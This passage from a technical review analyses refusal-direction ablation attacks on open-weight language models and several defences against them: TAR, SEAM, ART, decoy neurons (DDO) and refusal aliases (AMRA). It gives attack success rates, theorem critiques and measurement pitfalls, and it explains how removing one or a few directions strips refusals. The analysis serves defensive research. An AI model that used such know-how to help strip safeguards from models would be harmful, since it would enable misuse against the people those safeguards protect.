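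| Best result in the main table | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The last row of the main table is probably mislabeled. It is labeled as a simple mixture of prompts from all 11 categories, but the appendix gives the same numbers for more selectively chosen prompt sets, and the simple mixture does much worse there. The figures for Llama and Gemma are also the best of five samples.

Even so, one well-chosen direction removes most refusals. On Gemma, the most effective direction removes 81.1% of them, while directions estimated from incomplete requests or requests for professional advice remove none. A tester who used only the weaker directions would have concluded that this undefended model was almost immune to ablation. The results for extended refusals may likewise overstate the defended models' robustness. Abu Shairah and colleagues searched over layers and token positions, and their attack worked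 well on the undefended models, but they do not report trying other prompt sets on the defended ones.

Some larger models may resist the removal of a single direction somewhat better than smaller ones. Winninger reports in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) that removing one direction was enough in smaller models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more. On Qwen3-8B, the attack had to remove at least three directions to succeed on more than half of the harmful requests. Size alone is unlikely to explain this result, since Arditi and colleagues, who used a different estimation method, found an effective single direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Needing to remove three directions delays an attacker only slightly, because some attacks already remove several at once.

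### What the neutral overview could give away

An extended refusal always gives the user some information before declining. In the phishing example, this is harmless, since any encyclopaedia explains that spoofed emails appear to come from a trusted sender. For a question about making a poison or a weapon, the overview could name the materials or outline the method, and the user would still have that information after the refusal.

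GPT-4o wrote the overviews in the training data, so most of them are probably safe. But the fine-tuned model writes its own overviews for new requests, and ablation might make these more specific without removing the refusal that follows. Abu Shairah and colleagues don't score the overviews separately, so their results can't show whether this happens.

A safe/unsafe judge is poorly suited to detecting an overview that reveals too much. It gives one verdict on the whole reply, and may well mark the reply as safe because an apology and a paragraph on ethics follow the overview. The judge can also overstate how often a model refuses. If ablation removed the explicit refusal and left only a harmless overview, the judge would still mark the reply as safe, and the measured refusal rate would stay high even though the model no longer refuses.

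Replies that partly help are also difficult for people to classify. Joad and colleagues had three annotators label 450 replies as refusals or non-refusals, and compared their labels with those of the classifier WildGuard. The annotators disagreed on about 11% of the replies, many of which asked for clarification or mentioned a limitation before offering some help. WildGuard matched the majority label on 96.3% of the replies where the annotators agreed, but on 89.5% of all replies. Extended refusals also combine information with a refusal, so both human and automatic labels may be less reliable for them than for a plain "I cannot help with that".

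Phrase matching has the opposite problem. The matcher that Brugere and colleagues describe searches only the first 150 characters of a reply for refusal phrases. An extended refusal may not have finished its overview by then, so the matcher would count it as compliance. Most of the attacks in their test suite also use this matcher to choose which layer to ablate, so the suite would need a different detector to test extended refusals fairly. A graded harm score for the overview alone and a separate check for an explicit refusal would measure both what the model reveals and whether it still declines.

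## Abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) and safeguards against fine-tuning

Several safeguards for open-weight models aim to stop harmful fine-tuning rather than ablation. In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues tested whether two of them, TAR and SEAM, also withstand ablation. Ablation still made the models answer harmful requests, even though it involves no training and removes only a single direction, while fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. Kuo and colleagues then proposed abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which follows TAR's general approach but trains against ablation.

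They argue that a pretrained model already contains the information needed to answer many harmful requests. Fine-tuning often only removes the refusal, which ablation does with far less effort.

### TAR and SEAM

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. At each training step, TAR fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, typically for 64 steps, and measures how far the copy now prefers harmful replies to refusals. It then updates the original weights to make the attacked copy safer. With θ as the original weights and θ′ as the copy's weights after the simulated attack, and leaving out the constants that balance the two terms, the update is

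θ ← θ − η · (gradient of the safety loss at θ′ + gradient of the benign loss at θ)

The benign loss keeps the probability of ordinary text high and the residual stream close to its starting values. Successful training reaches weights from which fine-tuning cannot easily restore compliance. Tamirisa and colleagues considered only attackers who fine-tune, and even against them, the refusal version of TAR helped only modestly. On Llama-3-8B, it lowered the average success rate of five fine-tuning attacks from 72.5% to 63.9%, while the MT-Bench conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

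With SEAM, an attacker can still fine-tune the model, but the result is meant to be useless. In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) train the model so that the gradients of its harmful and benign losses point in opposite directions. A gradient points the way a loss rises fastest, so an attacker lowers the harmful loss by moving the weights against its gradient. Suppose the harmful gradient is (−3, 1) and the benign gradient is (2, 0). A step of (0.3, −0.1) lowers the harmful loss by about 1.0 but raises the benign loss by about 0.6. SEAM also trains the model to refuse, and makes harmful replies less likely so that the attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model. Under the strongest fine-tuning attack in the main comparison, the defended Llama-2-7B's average score on general ability tests fell from about 51% to below 30%.

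SEAM works only against an attacker who fine-tunes the model with harmful gradients. Ablation changes the weights by −r̂r̂ᵀW, and SEAM's training does not make that change damage the model's general ability. In Kuo and colleagues' test, ablation did not make a SEAM version of Llama-3.1-8B self-destruct. Its MMLU score was 63.0 before ablation and 61.5 after.

### Ablation against the two safeguards

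The table gives Kuo and colleagues' attack success rates on Llama-3.1-8B before and after ablation. BeaverTails is a collection of harmful requests in 14 categories.

| Requests | Undefended | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gives almost no protection on AdvBench and HarmBench and only a little on BeaverTails. TAR's figures are much better, but several details make them hard to trust.

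These rates again count a request as broken if any of 96 ablated copies answered it harmfully. Kuo and colleagues also report BeaverTails results for attackers who try fewer copies:

| Copies tried | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| 1, chosen at random | 4% | 5% |
| 1, chosen on separate prompts | 58% | 6% |
| 10, chosen on separate prompts | 70% | 15% |
| All 96 | 73% | 26% |

A single well-chosen ablated copy breaks SEAM on most requests, so SEAM's failure doesn't depend on the generous counting rule. For TAR, the best single copy complies with hardly more requests than the unattacked model. The 26% comes from many copies that each fail to refuse a few requests, and some of those failures may be due only to the larger number of attempts. Drawing 96 replies to each request from the unablated model would have shown how many failures to expect from repeated attempts alone.

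Other results suggest that the first table understates TAR's weakness. For the same search over all 96 copies, a later table in the paper reports success rates against TAR of 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench, compared with 62% and 33% in the first table. The 77% is more plausible than the 33%, because five randomly chosen copies already reach 52% on HarmBench.

The choice of judge matters even more. When Kuo and colleagues scored BeaverTails replies with a different safety classifier, ablation succeeded 83% of the time against TAR instead of 26%. The two tests also used different prompts and possibly different training runs, so the judge may not explain the whole gap.

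The judges may disagree partly because TAR makes the model less capable. TAR's version of Llama-3.1-8B scores 47.4 on MMLU, compared with 68.0 for the undefended model. Random guessing scores 25, so TAR removes about half of the model's margin over chance. A model this impaired may start to comply but give poor or confused help, which one judge could count as harmful and a stricter one as harmless.

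Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) also found this damage in *TamperBench* when they tested the Llama-3-8B weights released by TAR's developers, so it is not limited to Kuo and colleagues' training. The TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. TAR lowered the worst harm score after fine-tuning by only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

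Kuo and colleagues offer another explanation for TAR's advantage over SEAM. They plotted activations after ablation and found that harmful and harmless prompts stayed further apart in the TAR model. They suggest that a model that can still distinguish the two can still refuse. The plot is consistent with this explanation, but the greater separation could also come from a general disturbance of the activations.

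TAR's resistance also doesn't carry over to Gemma-3-1B, where ablation raises attack success on BeaverTails from 5% to 76%. Kuo and colleagues trained their TAR models with 4 to 16 steps of simulated fine-tuning instead of 64, to balance harmful compliance against refusals of benign requests. A longer simulation might have given a different result, though TAR's objective doesn't directly address ablation.

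### How ART works

ART keeps TAR's structure and replaces the simulated fine-tuning with a simulated ablation. It measures harmful compliance by cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to each token of a given reply. A low cross-entropy on a harmful reply means that the model is likely to write it. One training step runs as follows:

1. Sample a batch of harmful replies, y⁻, and safe replies, y⁺, together with their prompts.
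2. Compute a difference in means at every layer. For each layer, make a copy of the model in which only that layer can no longer write along its direction.
3. Find the copy whose cross-entropy on the harmful replies has fallen most. This is the most damaging single-layer ablation.
4. Compute a loss on that copy that rewards it for making the harmful replies unlikely, and take the gradient at the copy's weights.
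5. Apply this gradient to the original weights, along with the gradient of a separate loss that keeps safe replies likely in the unablated model.

With CE for cross-entropy, θ̃ for the ablated weights and ε for a small constant, the losses and update are

ablation loss = −log(CE(y⁻ at θ̃) + ε)

safe-reply loss = CE(y⁺ at θ)

θ ← θ − η · (gradient of the ablation loss at θ̃ + 2 · gradient of the safe-reply loss at θ)

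The logarithm keeps the ablation loss from dominating. Raising the cross-entropy on harmful replies from 2 to 4 lowers the loss by 0.69, but raising it from 10 to 12 lowers it by only 0.18. Without the logarithm, the model could keep reducing its loss at the same rate by making harmful text ever less likely, even as everything else got worse. To save compute, Kuo and colleagues search for the most damaging layer only every ten steps.

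ART computes a gradient at the ablated weights and applies it to the original weights, an approximation that is fairly harmless. Suppose the ablation fully removes r̂, so that W′ = (I − r̂r̂ᵀ)W, and let G be the gradient with respect to W′. If r̂ stays fixed, the exact gradient with respect to W is (I − r̂r̂ᵀ)G, whereas ART uses G. The two differ only in the ablated layer and only along r̂, so ablating the same direction again would remove the difference. TAR's approximation is cruder, because it ignores how 64 steps of fine-tuning transform the weights.

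The bigger omission is that the shortcut treats r̂ as fixed. ART re-estimates the direction during training, but its gradient doesn't account for how changing the weights would change the estimate. ART can therefore train the model to withstand an ablation, but it can't directly optimize the weights to make the attacker's measurement inaccurate.

The paper also doesn't make clear how ART estimates the direction. It uses y⁺ for benign prompts when describing the attack, but for safe replies to harmful prompts when describing the training data. If y⁺ and y⁻ answer the same prompt, the activations at the prompt's last token are identical and their difference is zero, so the direction would have to come from the reply tokens. An attacker normally measures the direction at the last prompt token, and training against a somewhat different direction could make ART less effective.

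*Fool's Gold* provides cleaner evidence that training on a simulated ablation can work. In one experiment, Qwen3-14B learned to write a harmless marker string in response to certain prompts. After training with simulated ablation, the model wrote the marker in 0.55% of replies before a real ablation and 99.98% after it. With ordinary training, the rates were 78.31% before and 0.14% after. Both versions were trained with the same constraints on the unablated model. A model can therefore learn a behaviour under simulated ablation and show it reliably under the real attack, at least when the behaviour is simple.

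### Making harmful text unlikely

ReFAT and DeepRefusal train the model to write a refusal while the refusal direction is missing. ART's ablation loss only makes certain harmful replies unlikely in the ablated model. Suppose that model gives probability 0.6 to a harmful opening, 0.1 to a refusal and 0.3 to everything else. Training could move the 0.6 to the refusal, or equally to a change of subject, a confused question or gibberish. The safe-reply loss does not determine which of these happens, because it applies only to the unablated model.

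A confused ablated model may be acceptable to a developer who only wants to deny help to attackers. But the ablated and original models share the same weights, so the confusion can also appear in normal use. Brugere and colleagues, who later ranked ART third of seven defences by average score, quote an ART model that responded to a harmless question about blog headlines with a claim not to understand it.

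Training a model to make particular replies less likely may also leave it able to produce the same content in other ways. Tamirisa and colleagues tried a similar objective while developing TAR's restrictions on dangerous knowledge, maximising the simulated attacker's cross-entropy loss. The loss rose sharply in the first few fine-tuning steps, then quickly fell again. They switched to an objective that makes the model's predictions as uncertain as possible, which remained effective throughout the simulated attack. Ablation involves no further training, so an attacker who only ablates cannot bring the loss back down in this way, but one who also fine-tunes might.

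### Results for ART

Kuo and colleagues trained ART for 200 steps on Gemma-3-1B, both alone and on top of the other safeguards. In each table cell, the first figure is without ART and the second is with it. The attack success rates are for BeaverTails, again counting any successful copy.

| Starting model | Ablation | Ablation and prefilling | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93% → 49% | 96% → 67% | 0% → 11% |
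| SEAM | 80% → 64% | 76% → 68% | 3% → 9% |
| TAR | 76% → 55% | 66% → 56% | 13.5% → 5% |

ART lowers the success rate of ablation in all three cases, though the attacker still succeeds on about half of the requests or more. Ablation succeeds least often against ART alone, so combining it with SEAM or TAR adds no protection against that attack. Prefilling undoes much of the gain, raising the success rate against ART alone from 49% to 67%.

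The refusals of benign prompts are a serious drawback. The test prompts are ordinary instructions, not the dangerous-sounding questions that most over-refusal tests use, and the undefended model refused none of them. The count relies on stock refusal phrases, so it would miss evasive replies like the one about blog headlines. TAR's benign refusal rate falls instead of rising, perhaps because ART's loss on safe replies repairs some of the damage TAR did.

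It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from simulating ablation, because Kuo and colleagues do not report a control model trained for 200 more steps on safe replies without the simulated attack. Results also seem to vary between runs. For SEAM on Llama-3.2-1B, three tables give 23%, 38% and 43% for what appears to be the same ablation test on BeaverTails. The 44-point drop for ART alone is well above this 20-point spread, but the 16-point drop on SEAM is within it.

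Another test compares fine-tuning and ablation attacks on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 steps of ART. The fine-tuning attack is fairly mild, since only one in ten of its training examples is harmful. The test's ablation figures are higher than those in the first table because it uses a different judge.

| Model | Fine-tuning succeeds | Ablation succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
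| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM with ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR with ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

Robustness to one attack mostly doesn't carry over to the other. ART lowers the success rate of ablation by 34 points but doesn't change that of fine-tuning. TAR lowers the success rate of fine-tuning by 26 points and that of ablation by 16, some of which may reflect the model's lost ability. Protecting against both attacks requires training against both, and combining TAR and ART roughly matches the better of the two methods on each attack. The combination still fails on 43% of requests after mild fine-tuning and on two thirds after ablation.

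SEAM does much worse here than in its own paper. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on data that was one-fifth harmful and measured a harm score of 0.095, compared with 0.766 for the undefended model. They took both SEAM's training requests and the attack's harmful examples from BeaverTails, whereas Kuo and colleagues trained SEAM on a different dataset. The base models and measures differ too, but SEAM's protection may depend on the defender and the attacker using closely matched data.

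Stronger fine-tuning removes most of TAR's advantage as well. Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of nine attacks separately for each of 21 models, allowing at most a 10% relative loss on MMLU-Pro. At least one attack raised the harm score above 0.74 on every model, including those with defences such as ReFAT and circuit breakers.

### Removing knowledge instead of hardening refusal

Kuo and colleagues conclude that safeguards that suppress refusal failures but leave harmful knowledge in the model will remain exploitable, and that robust safety will require removing that knowledge. Ablation can only release information already in the model, so if the weights contain no instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, removing the refusal direction cannot make the model produce them.

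But their experiments do not test this alternative. They show that five safeguards against fine-tuning and one initial defence against ablation leave a large gap, and they do not include ReFAT or DeepRefusal. On Llama-3-8B, DeepRefusal cut the success rate of ablation to 0.2% without removing any knowledge. Its own developers measured this using a narrower attack, but the result is still a reason to doubt that hardened refusals must fail against ablation. The case for removing knowledge is stronger when the attacker can also fine-tune.

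Unlearning tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, but the results are usually shallow. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites work in which adversarial fine-tuning, harmless fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, jailbreaks and even rephrased questions recovered the supposedly erased information.

Tamirisa and colleagues measured the problem with multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where guessing scores 25%. The undefended Llama-3-8B scored 70.5%. RMU, an unlearning method, lowered this to 31.2%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it back to an average of 64.9%. With TAR's knowledge-restricting version, the average after attacks was 35.2%, a far better result than TAR achieved for refusal. The loss of general ability was again large, with accuracy on the other MMLU subjects falling from 67.3% to 54.7%.

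Filtering the pretraining data prevents the model from learning dangerous material. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents. The method worked better on larger models. Their largest models performed on medicine roughly as if they had been trained with 7,000 times less compute.

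In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on filtered data while also suppressing its medical knowledge. To match an unfiltered model's predictions on medical text, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as with filtering alone.

Glarou and Jaggi's figure measures resistance to relearning, a much harder test than ablation. But both results come from small models and a subject with clear boundaries. Dangerous biology overlaps with useful biology, and *Beyond Data Filtering* identifies getting good labels at scale as a critical obstacle. *Fool's Gold* points out that filtering also can't be applied to a model that has already finished pretraining. Its developer would have to retrain it from scratch.

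The most important limit of filtering is that many harmful requests require no special knowledge. BeaverTails, on which Kuo and colleagues ran most of their tests, covers many everyday kinds of harm as well as technical ones. A model that can write a polite letter can also write a threatening one, and a model that understands advertising can help with a scam. No filter could remove these abilities without ruining the model, so refusal is the only protection the weights can offer against such requests. Filtering suits a few subjects where detailed information is both scarce and very dangerous, and even there an attacker might supply some of the missing facts in the prompt.

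*Fool's Gold* takes a third approach, which leaves the knowledge in the model and assumes that refusal will fail. Like ART, it trains on a simulated ablation, but it teaches the ablated model to give fluent answers that contain a critical error. On seven of eight models, a judge found a fatal flaw in 51–90% of the replies to new questions about chemical and biological hazards. The protection depends on the attacker being unable to check the answers. A test attack that combined 64 replies to each question recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of prompts on Qwen3-14B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B. Someone who downloads an ablated copy for an innocent purpose could also receive confident falsehoods without knowing that the model was trained to produce them.

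## Decoys and aliases that mislead the estimate of the refusal direction

ART's gradient treats the attacker's estimated direction as fixed, so its training cannot directly make that estimate wrong. Three defences from August and September 2026 try to mislead the estimate by changing the activations it is computed from, while keeping the model's own refusal mechanism. Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO), by Muhamed and colleagues, adds a large false signal. Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases (AMRA), by Truong, disguises the real refusal signal. *Bait-and-Recover* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) distorts the real signal at one layer and repairs it at the next.

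DDO leaves the original refusal direction in control of refusal, so anyone who had measured it before the edit could probably still remove it.

### How the decoy neurons work

Each neuron in the MLP of a model like Llama-3 takes two readings of its input, multiplies them (after passing one through a smooth gate), and writes the product to the residual stream along a fixed vector. Muhamed and colleagues choose neurons with the smallest output weights, which contribute little, and give them a new job. Let a be the refusal coordinate, meaning the component of the MLP's input along the refusal direction r̂. The edited neuron adds

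decoy = s · βa²σ(βa) · u

Here u is a unit vector perpendicular to r̂, s and β are positive constants, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises from 0 to 1. For negative a, the factor σ(βa) keeps the neuron's output near zero. For large positive a, σ(βa) is close to 1, so the decoy grows with the square of a. With β = 1.3, the value for Llama-3-8B, the gate βa²σ(βa) is about 0.2 at a = −3, 1.0 at a = 1 and 11.5 at a = 3. Harmful prompts have higher refusal coordinates, so they get much larger decoys than benign prompts, and the difference in means turns towards u.

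The main version for Llama-3-8B edits one neuron in each of layers 6 to 14. Ablating a single layer noticeably reduces refusal only at some layers between 8 and 31, so the decoys start just upstream of those layers. Without any attack, Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate fell from 93% to 68% when decoys were placed among the layers that control refusal, but stayed at 93% when they were placed upstream.

The developer can overwrite a neuron's old weights or add the new weights to them, and neither method is reliably better. On Mistral-7B, ablation succeeded on 42% of requests after overwriting and 0% after adding. On GLM-4-9B, it succeeded on 2% after overwriting and 48% after adding. Muhamed and colleagues found no simple rule that predicts which method will work, so they try both on every model.

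### Four losses and a simulated ablation

The original weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts the decoy directions u, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. A separate search sets β and s. The loss has four terms:

loss = refusal loss + retention loss + λ · confusion loss + first-token loss

- The refusal loss keeps refusals likely on harmful prompts.
- The retention loss is the KL divergence from the original model's output on harmless prompts.
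- The confusion loss simulates the attack. It re-estimates the difference in means on the current defended weights, ablates it, and penalises any change in the model's output.
- The first-token loss makes the likeliest refusal opening ("I", "Sorry" or "cannot") score at least as high as the likeliest opening that agrees ("Sure" or "Here").

The simulated attack is differentiable, so the gradient can include the effect of moving a decoy on the attacker's estimate. During development, the model learned to begin with "Sure, I'd be happy to" and then refuse, a loophole that the first-token loss closes.

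### What the theorem proves

Muhamed and colleagues also prove a bound on how well an attack can target the subspace that controls refusal. They define the overlap between this subspace and the directions an attacker removes. The overlap is 0 if the two are at right angles and 1 if they share a direction. When each consists of a single direction, the overlap is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them.

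Suppose the attacker computes the contrast between harmful and benign activations and removes its k strongest directions. Then

overlap ≤ (refusal part of the contrast) / (strength of the k-th direction removed)

If the decoys are at right angles to the refusal subspace, this becomes

overlap ≤ ρᵣ / (Dₖ − ρ)

where Dₖ is the strength of the k-th strongest decoy signal, ρ is the size of everything else in the contrast, and ρᵣ is the refusal part of that remainder. The bound applies only if Dₖ is larger than ρ.

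If the contrast is (3, 30), with a refusal signal of 3 and a decoy of 30, its direction is about (0.1, 0.995), so its overlap with refusal is about 0.1. The first bound also gives 0.1, and the second gives 3/(30 − 3), or about 0.11. With so little overlap, the attack seems harmless.

But suppose the benign mean is (0, 0) and a harmful activation is exactly (3, 30), where the first coordinate is the refusal signal and the second is the decoy. Projecting out the attacker's direction leaves (0, 0), so it removes both. The activation extends about 30 units along the attacker's direction, and about a tenth of that lies along the refusal direction, which accounts for all 3 units of refusal signal. A stronger decoy would not help, because projecting out the difference in means always makes the two means equal, whatever the difference consists of. With a contrast of (3, 300), the attacker's direction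 overlaps the refusal direction by only 0.01, but the projection still leaves (0, 0).

The theorem therefore doesn't explain why refusal would survive, because it bounds an angle and not how much of the refusal signal remains after the projection. To link overlap to behaviour, Muhamed and colleagues assume that compliance rises by at most some constant times the overlap. No constant would work in this example, because strengthening the decoy pushes the overlap towards zero while ablation still removes all of the refusal signal.

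### What the gate can explain

The gate helps because real prompts differ from the average. Suppose half of the harmful prompts have a refusal coordinate of 2 and the other half have 4. The next table compares a linear decoy, equal to ten times the refusal coordinate, with a gated decoy, equal to roughly three times the coordinate's square. Both give a mean of (3, 30), where the first number is the refusal coordinate and the second is the decoy.

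| Decoy | Weaker prompt | After ablation | Stronger prompt | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | (2, 20) | (0, 0) | (4, 40) | (0, 0) |
| Gated | (2, 12) | (0.79, −0.08) | (4, 48) | (−0.79, 0.08) |

With the linear decoy, every harmful activation lies along the removed direction, so ablation removes it entirely. With the gate, the weaker prompt keeps about 40% of its refusal signal, but the stronger one ends up on the far side of the benign mean. Their average signal is still zero, so this effect alone could not keep a model refusing nearly everything.

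The gate may protect refusal more in a model with many layers. In the standard test, the attacker measures each layer's direction while the model runs normally, then removes all of them at once. Removal in the early layers lowers the refusal coordinate before the later gates respond to it, and halving the coordinate cuts the decoy to about a quarter. A later activation with refusal coordinate 3 and decoy coordinate 30 might then become (1.5, 7.5). Removing the direction of (3, 30) from it leaves a refusal coordinate of 0.74, about half of the 1.5. If a later layer writes refusal with no decoy, as in (3, 0), the removal takes away only 1% of it.

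On this account, the ablation weakens the decoys, and its remaining directions, which are aimed at decoys, then mostly miss. I think this is the most likely explanation, but the experiments do not isolate it. It would also explain why an attacker who measures again after each removal is much more successful, with a worst-case success rate of 65%.

### What the experiments add

The component tests on Llama-3-8B are more informative than the theorem. Each row below changes one part of the full method.

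| Version | Ablation succeeds |
|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.1% |
| Random decoy directions | 72.3% |
| No confusion loss | 43.2% |
| No first-token loss | 41.8% |
| No retention loss | 22.4% |
| Full method | 1.8% |

Random decoys are at right angles to the refusal direction and pass through the gate, yet ablation still succeeds on 72.3% of requests. Training the decoys by gradient descent lowers this to 1.8%. Each decoy's vector u keeps a length of one, so training changes only where the decoys point, and the improvement must come from finding particular directions. The confusion loss matters because it measures the model's output after ablation, which the theorem does not cover.

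Linear decoys do even worse. In one variant of the attack, ablation succeeded on 92% of requests with a linear decoy and 42% with gated decoys in random directions. A search had tuned each mechanism's settings beforehand, and a single judge scored the results. The undefended model's rate on a comparable test was 80%, so the linear decoy gave no protection. The (3, 30) problem thus has only an experimental answer, which is that gated decoys can preserve refusal if the developer optimises them against a simulated ablation. Nobody has proved that they always will.

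### Spreading the decoys

An attacker can remove several directions at once, and one strong decoy may account for only the first of them. Adding more decoy vectors is not enough, because if all the neurons respond to the same refusal coordinate, their outputs rise and fall together and add up to a single direction. Muhamed and colleagues therefore divide the neurons into groups and tilt the direction each group responds to by a different random amount.

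Their theory describes the trade-off between a few strong decoys and many weaker ones. If the decoys have a total strength of B, measured as the square root of the summed squares, the k-th strongest can have a strength of at most B/√k, which it reaches when there are k equally strong decoys. With B = 30, a developer could have one decoy of strength 30 or four of strength 15. If everything else in the contrast has a strength of 3, using four decoys instead of one weakens the bound against removal of one direction from 0.11 to 0.25. But the bound stays at 0.25 when the attacker removes four directions, whereas a single decoy gives no bound in that case.

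In practice the split was very uneven. With four groups on Llama-3-8B, the strongest decoy signal measured 82.6, the second 5.6 and the fourth 1.2. The attack success rates were as follows.

| Directions removed | 1 group | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| 2 | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 8 | 2% | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| 16 | 5% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

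The first row clearly shows the drawback of spreading. Muhamed and colleagues see the benefit in the last row, but the rate there falls only from 5% to 2%. In a separate test of DDO with a single shared reading, the attack succeeded on 4% of requests when it removed one direction, 39% when it removed 16, and 79% when it removed 32. The gap between 39% and 5% for two similar single-group models is much larger than any gain from spreading in the table. Spreading may well help against stronger attackers, but these results don't establish that it does.

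### Standard ablation across models

The main results are averages over four attack variants and three judges. In each cell, the first figure is for the undefended model and the second is for DDO. The last column shows the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that the model answered.

| Model | Ablation succeeds | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 85.1% → 1.8% | 68.1 → 66.8 | 7.89 → 7.38 | 94.8% → 91.6% |
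| Yi-1.5-9B | 84.9% → 5.0% | 71.3 → 70.6 | 7.92 → 7.78 | 98.0% → 93.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7% → 8.0% | 76.6 → 76.6 | 6.78 → 7.15 | 94.8% → 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.5% → 0.0% | 73.4 → 73.6 | 8.35 → 8.43 | 80.4% → 83.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3% → 0.0% | 60.1 → 60.1 | 7.51 → 7.51 | 94.0% → 92.0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 87.0% → 2.0% | 70.3 → 70.3 | 7.78 → 7.78 | 96.8% → 90.8% |

DDO keeps the attack's success rate below 10% in all six model families and on seven other models of up to 24 billion parameters. Most losses in ability are small. A repair step can reduce over-refusal by projecting out a direction estimated from harmless prompts that the model refuses. On Llama-3-8B, this step raised the share of harmless prompts answered to 99.2%, and ablation succeeded on 1.0% of requests.

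The low success rate on Llama-3-8B doesn't seem to come from a broken model, since a version with eight decoy groups scored 7.67 on MT-Bench before ablation and 7.96 after. The defence also doesn't depend on the attacker having too little data. Raising the number of prompts from 32 to 1,024 per class left the success rate between 6% and 12%, with no upward trend. Those rates suggest that 1.8% is at the low end of what repeated tests would find.

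The attack is the weaker part of this evidence. Standard ablation selects the most effective direction, which should exclude candidates that consist mostly of decoy. Here the attacker removes each layer's direction without this selection. Muhamed and colleagues argue that this attack is at least as strong because it removes more directions in total. But Xie and colleagues trained a DeepRefusal variant on layer-wise directions, and it still failed when a single direction was removed, so robustness to one attack may not carry over to the other. An automated search that compares candidates succeeded on 18% of requests to the defended Llama-3-8B.

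Several other figures need care:

- On Qwen3-8B, one variant of the attack succeeded on 35% of requests in the test of decoy placement, even with the recommended upstream placement. That is hard to square with an average of 8.0% over four variants, unless the judges disagreed a lot or the settings differed.
- Without any attack, Mistral-7B's rate of recognisable refusals fell from 58% to 18% after the edit, while harmful answers to direct requests fell from 41% to 6%. Most replies were therefore neither a stock refusal nor a harmful answer. They could be refusals in other words or simply poor replies.
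- For Mistral-7B and GLM-4-9B, the MMLU and MT-Bench scores match the undefended model's to the last digit. That would be a surprising coincidence for edited models, and the scores may have been copied.

Muhamed and colleagues also tested an attacker who tries to find the edited neurons and switch them off before ablating. The attack success rate ranged from 4% to 17%, compared with 80% for the undefended model. These methods therefore did not easily undo the edits, but a better way to locate the neurons would make the defence much less useful.

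### The cost of DDO

One optimisation run takes about two minutes on a single GPU. The trained defences in the comparison take 1 to 15 hours per run, hence the speedup of 30 to 450 times claimed in the paper.

That ratio compares single runs, but DDO needs many runs. Its search makes 15 with overwriting and 15 with adding, which take about an hour in total before any evaluation. The trained defences got three to five runs each, which took between 3 and 75 hours, so the whole DDO search is roughly 3 to 75 times faster. An hour per model is still practical for a platform that hosts many models, and a large developer could afford any of these defences.

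### Refusal aliases

AMRA replaces the refusal signal instead of adding a larger one next to it. For each matrix W that writes to the residual stream in the chosen layers, Truong finds the main direction r along which its outputs differ between harmful and benign prompts. The method then draws a random vector v, the alias, and changes the matrix to

W′ = W + (v − r)rᵀW

The new matrix writes along v whatever the old one wrote along r. If r = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1.6), an output of (4, 1) becomes (0, 7.4). An alias for Llama-3-8B also has a length of about 1.6, since each of its 4,096 coordinates has a standard deviation of 0.025.

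Later layers would not recognise the alias, so AMRA also corrects the matrices that read from the stream. It records activations with and without the aliases and fits a correction M that turns the altered activations back into the original ones as closely as possible:

W_new = W + WM

The correction covers only the strongest directions in the altered activations, 8 for Llama-3-8B and 16 for Gemma-2-9B. Anything outside them stays uncorrected.

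This swap is linear, so it only moves the refusal signal to a new direction, which an attacker can find by estimating it again. Muhamed and colleagues tried a similar edit that rotates the refusal direction, and ablating the re-estimated direction still succeeded on 68% of requests.

AMRA may do better because its aliases seem to differ from matrix to matrix. Suppose one layer writes its refusal signal as (4, 0) and the next adds (0, 4). After both layers, the contrast is (4, 4), and removing its direction leaves nothing. But removing the same direction after the first layer turns (4, 0) into (2, −2), so the modules in between still receive part of the signal. Truong does not report a comparison with a single alias shared by every matrix, which would test this explanation.

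### Results for refusal aliases

Truong tested AMRA the same way as circuit breakers, with a re-estimated direction and a refusal score where higher means more refusal. Each cell gives the undefended model first and AMRA second.

| Model | Refusal score, no attack | Refusal score, after ablation | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.03 → 10.24 | 5.69 → 7.85 | 69.1 → 68.8 | 70.2 → 68.8 |
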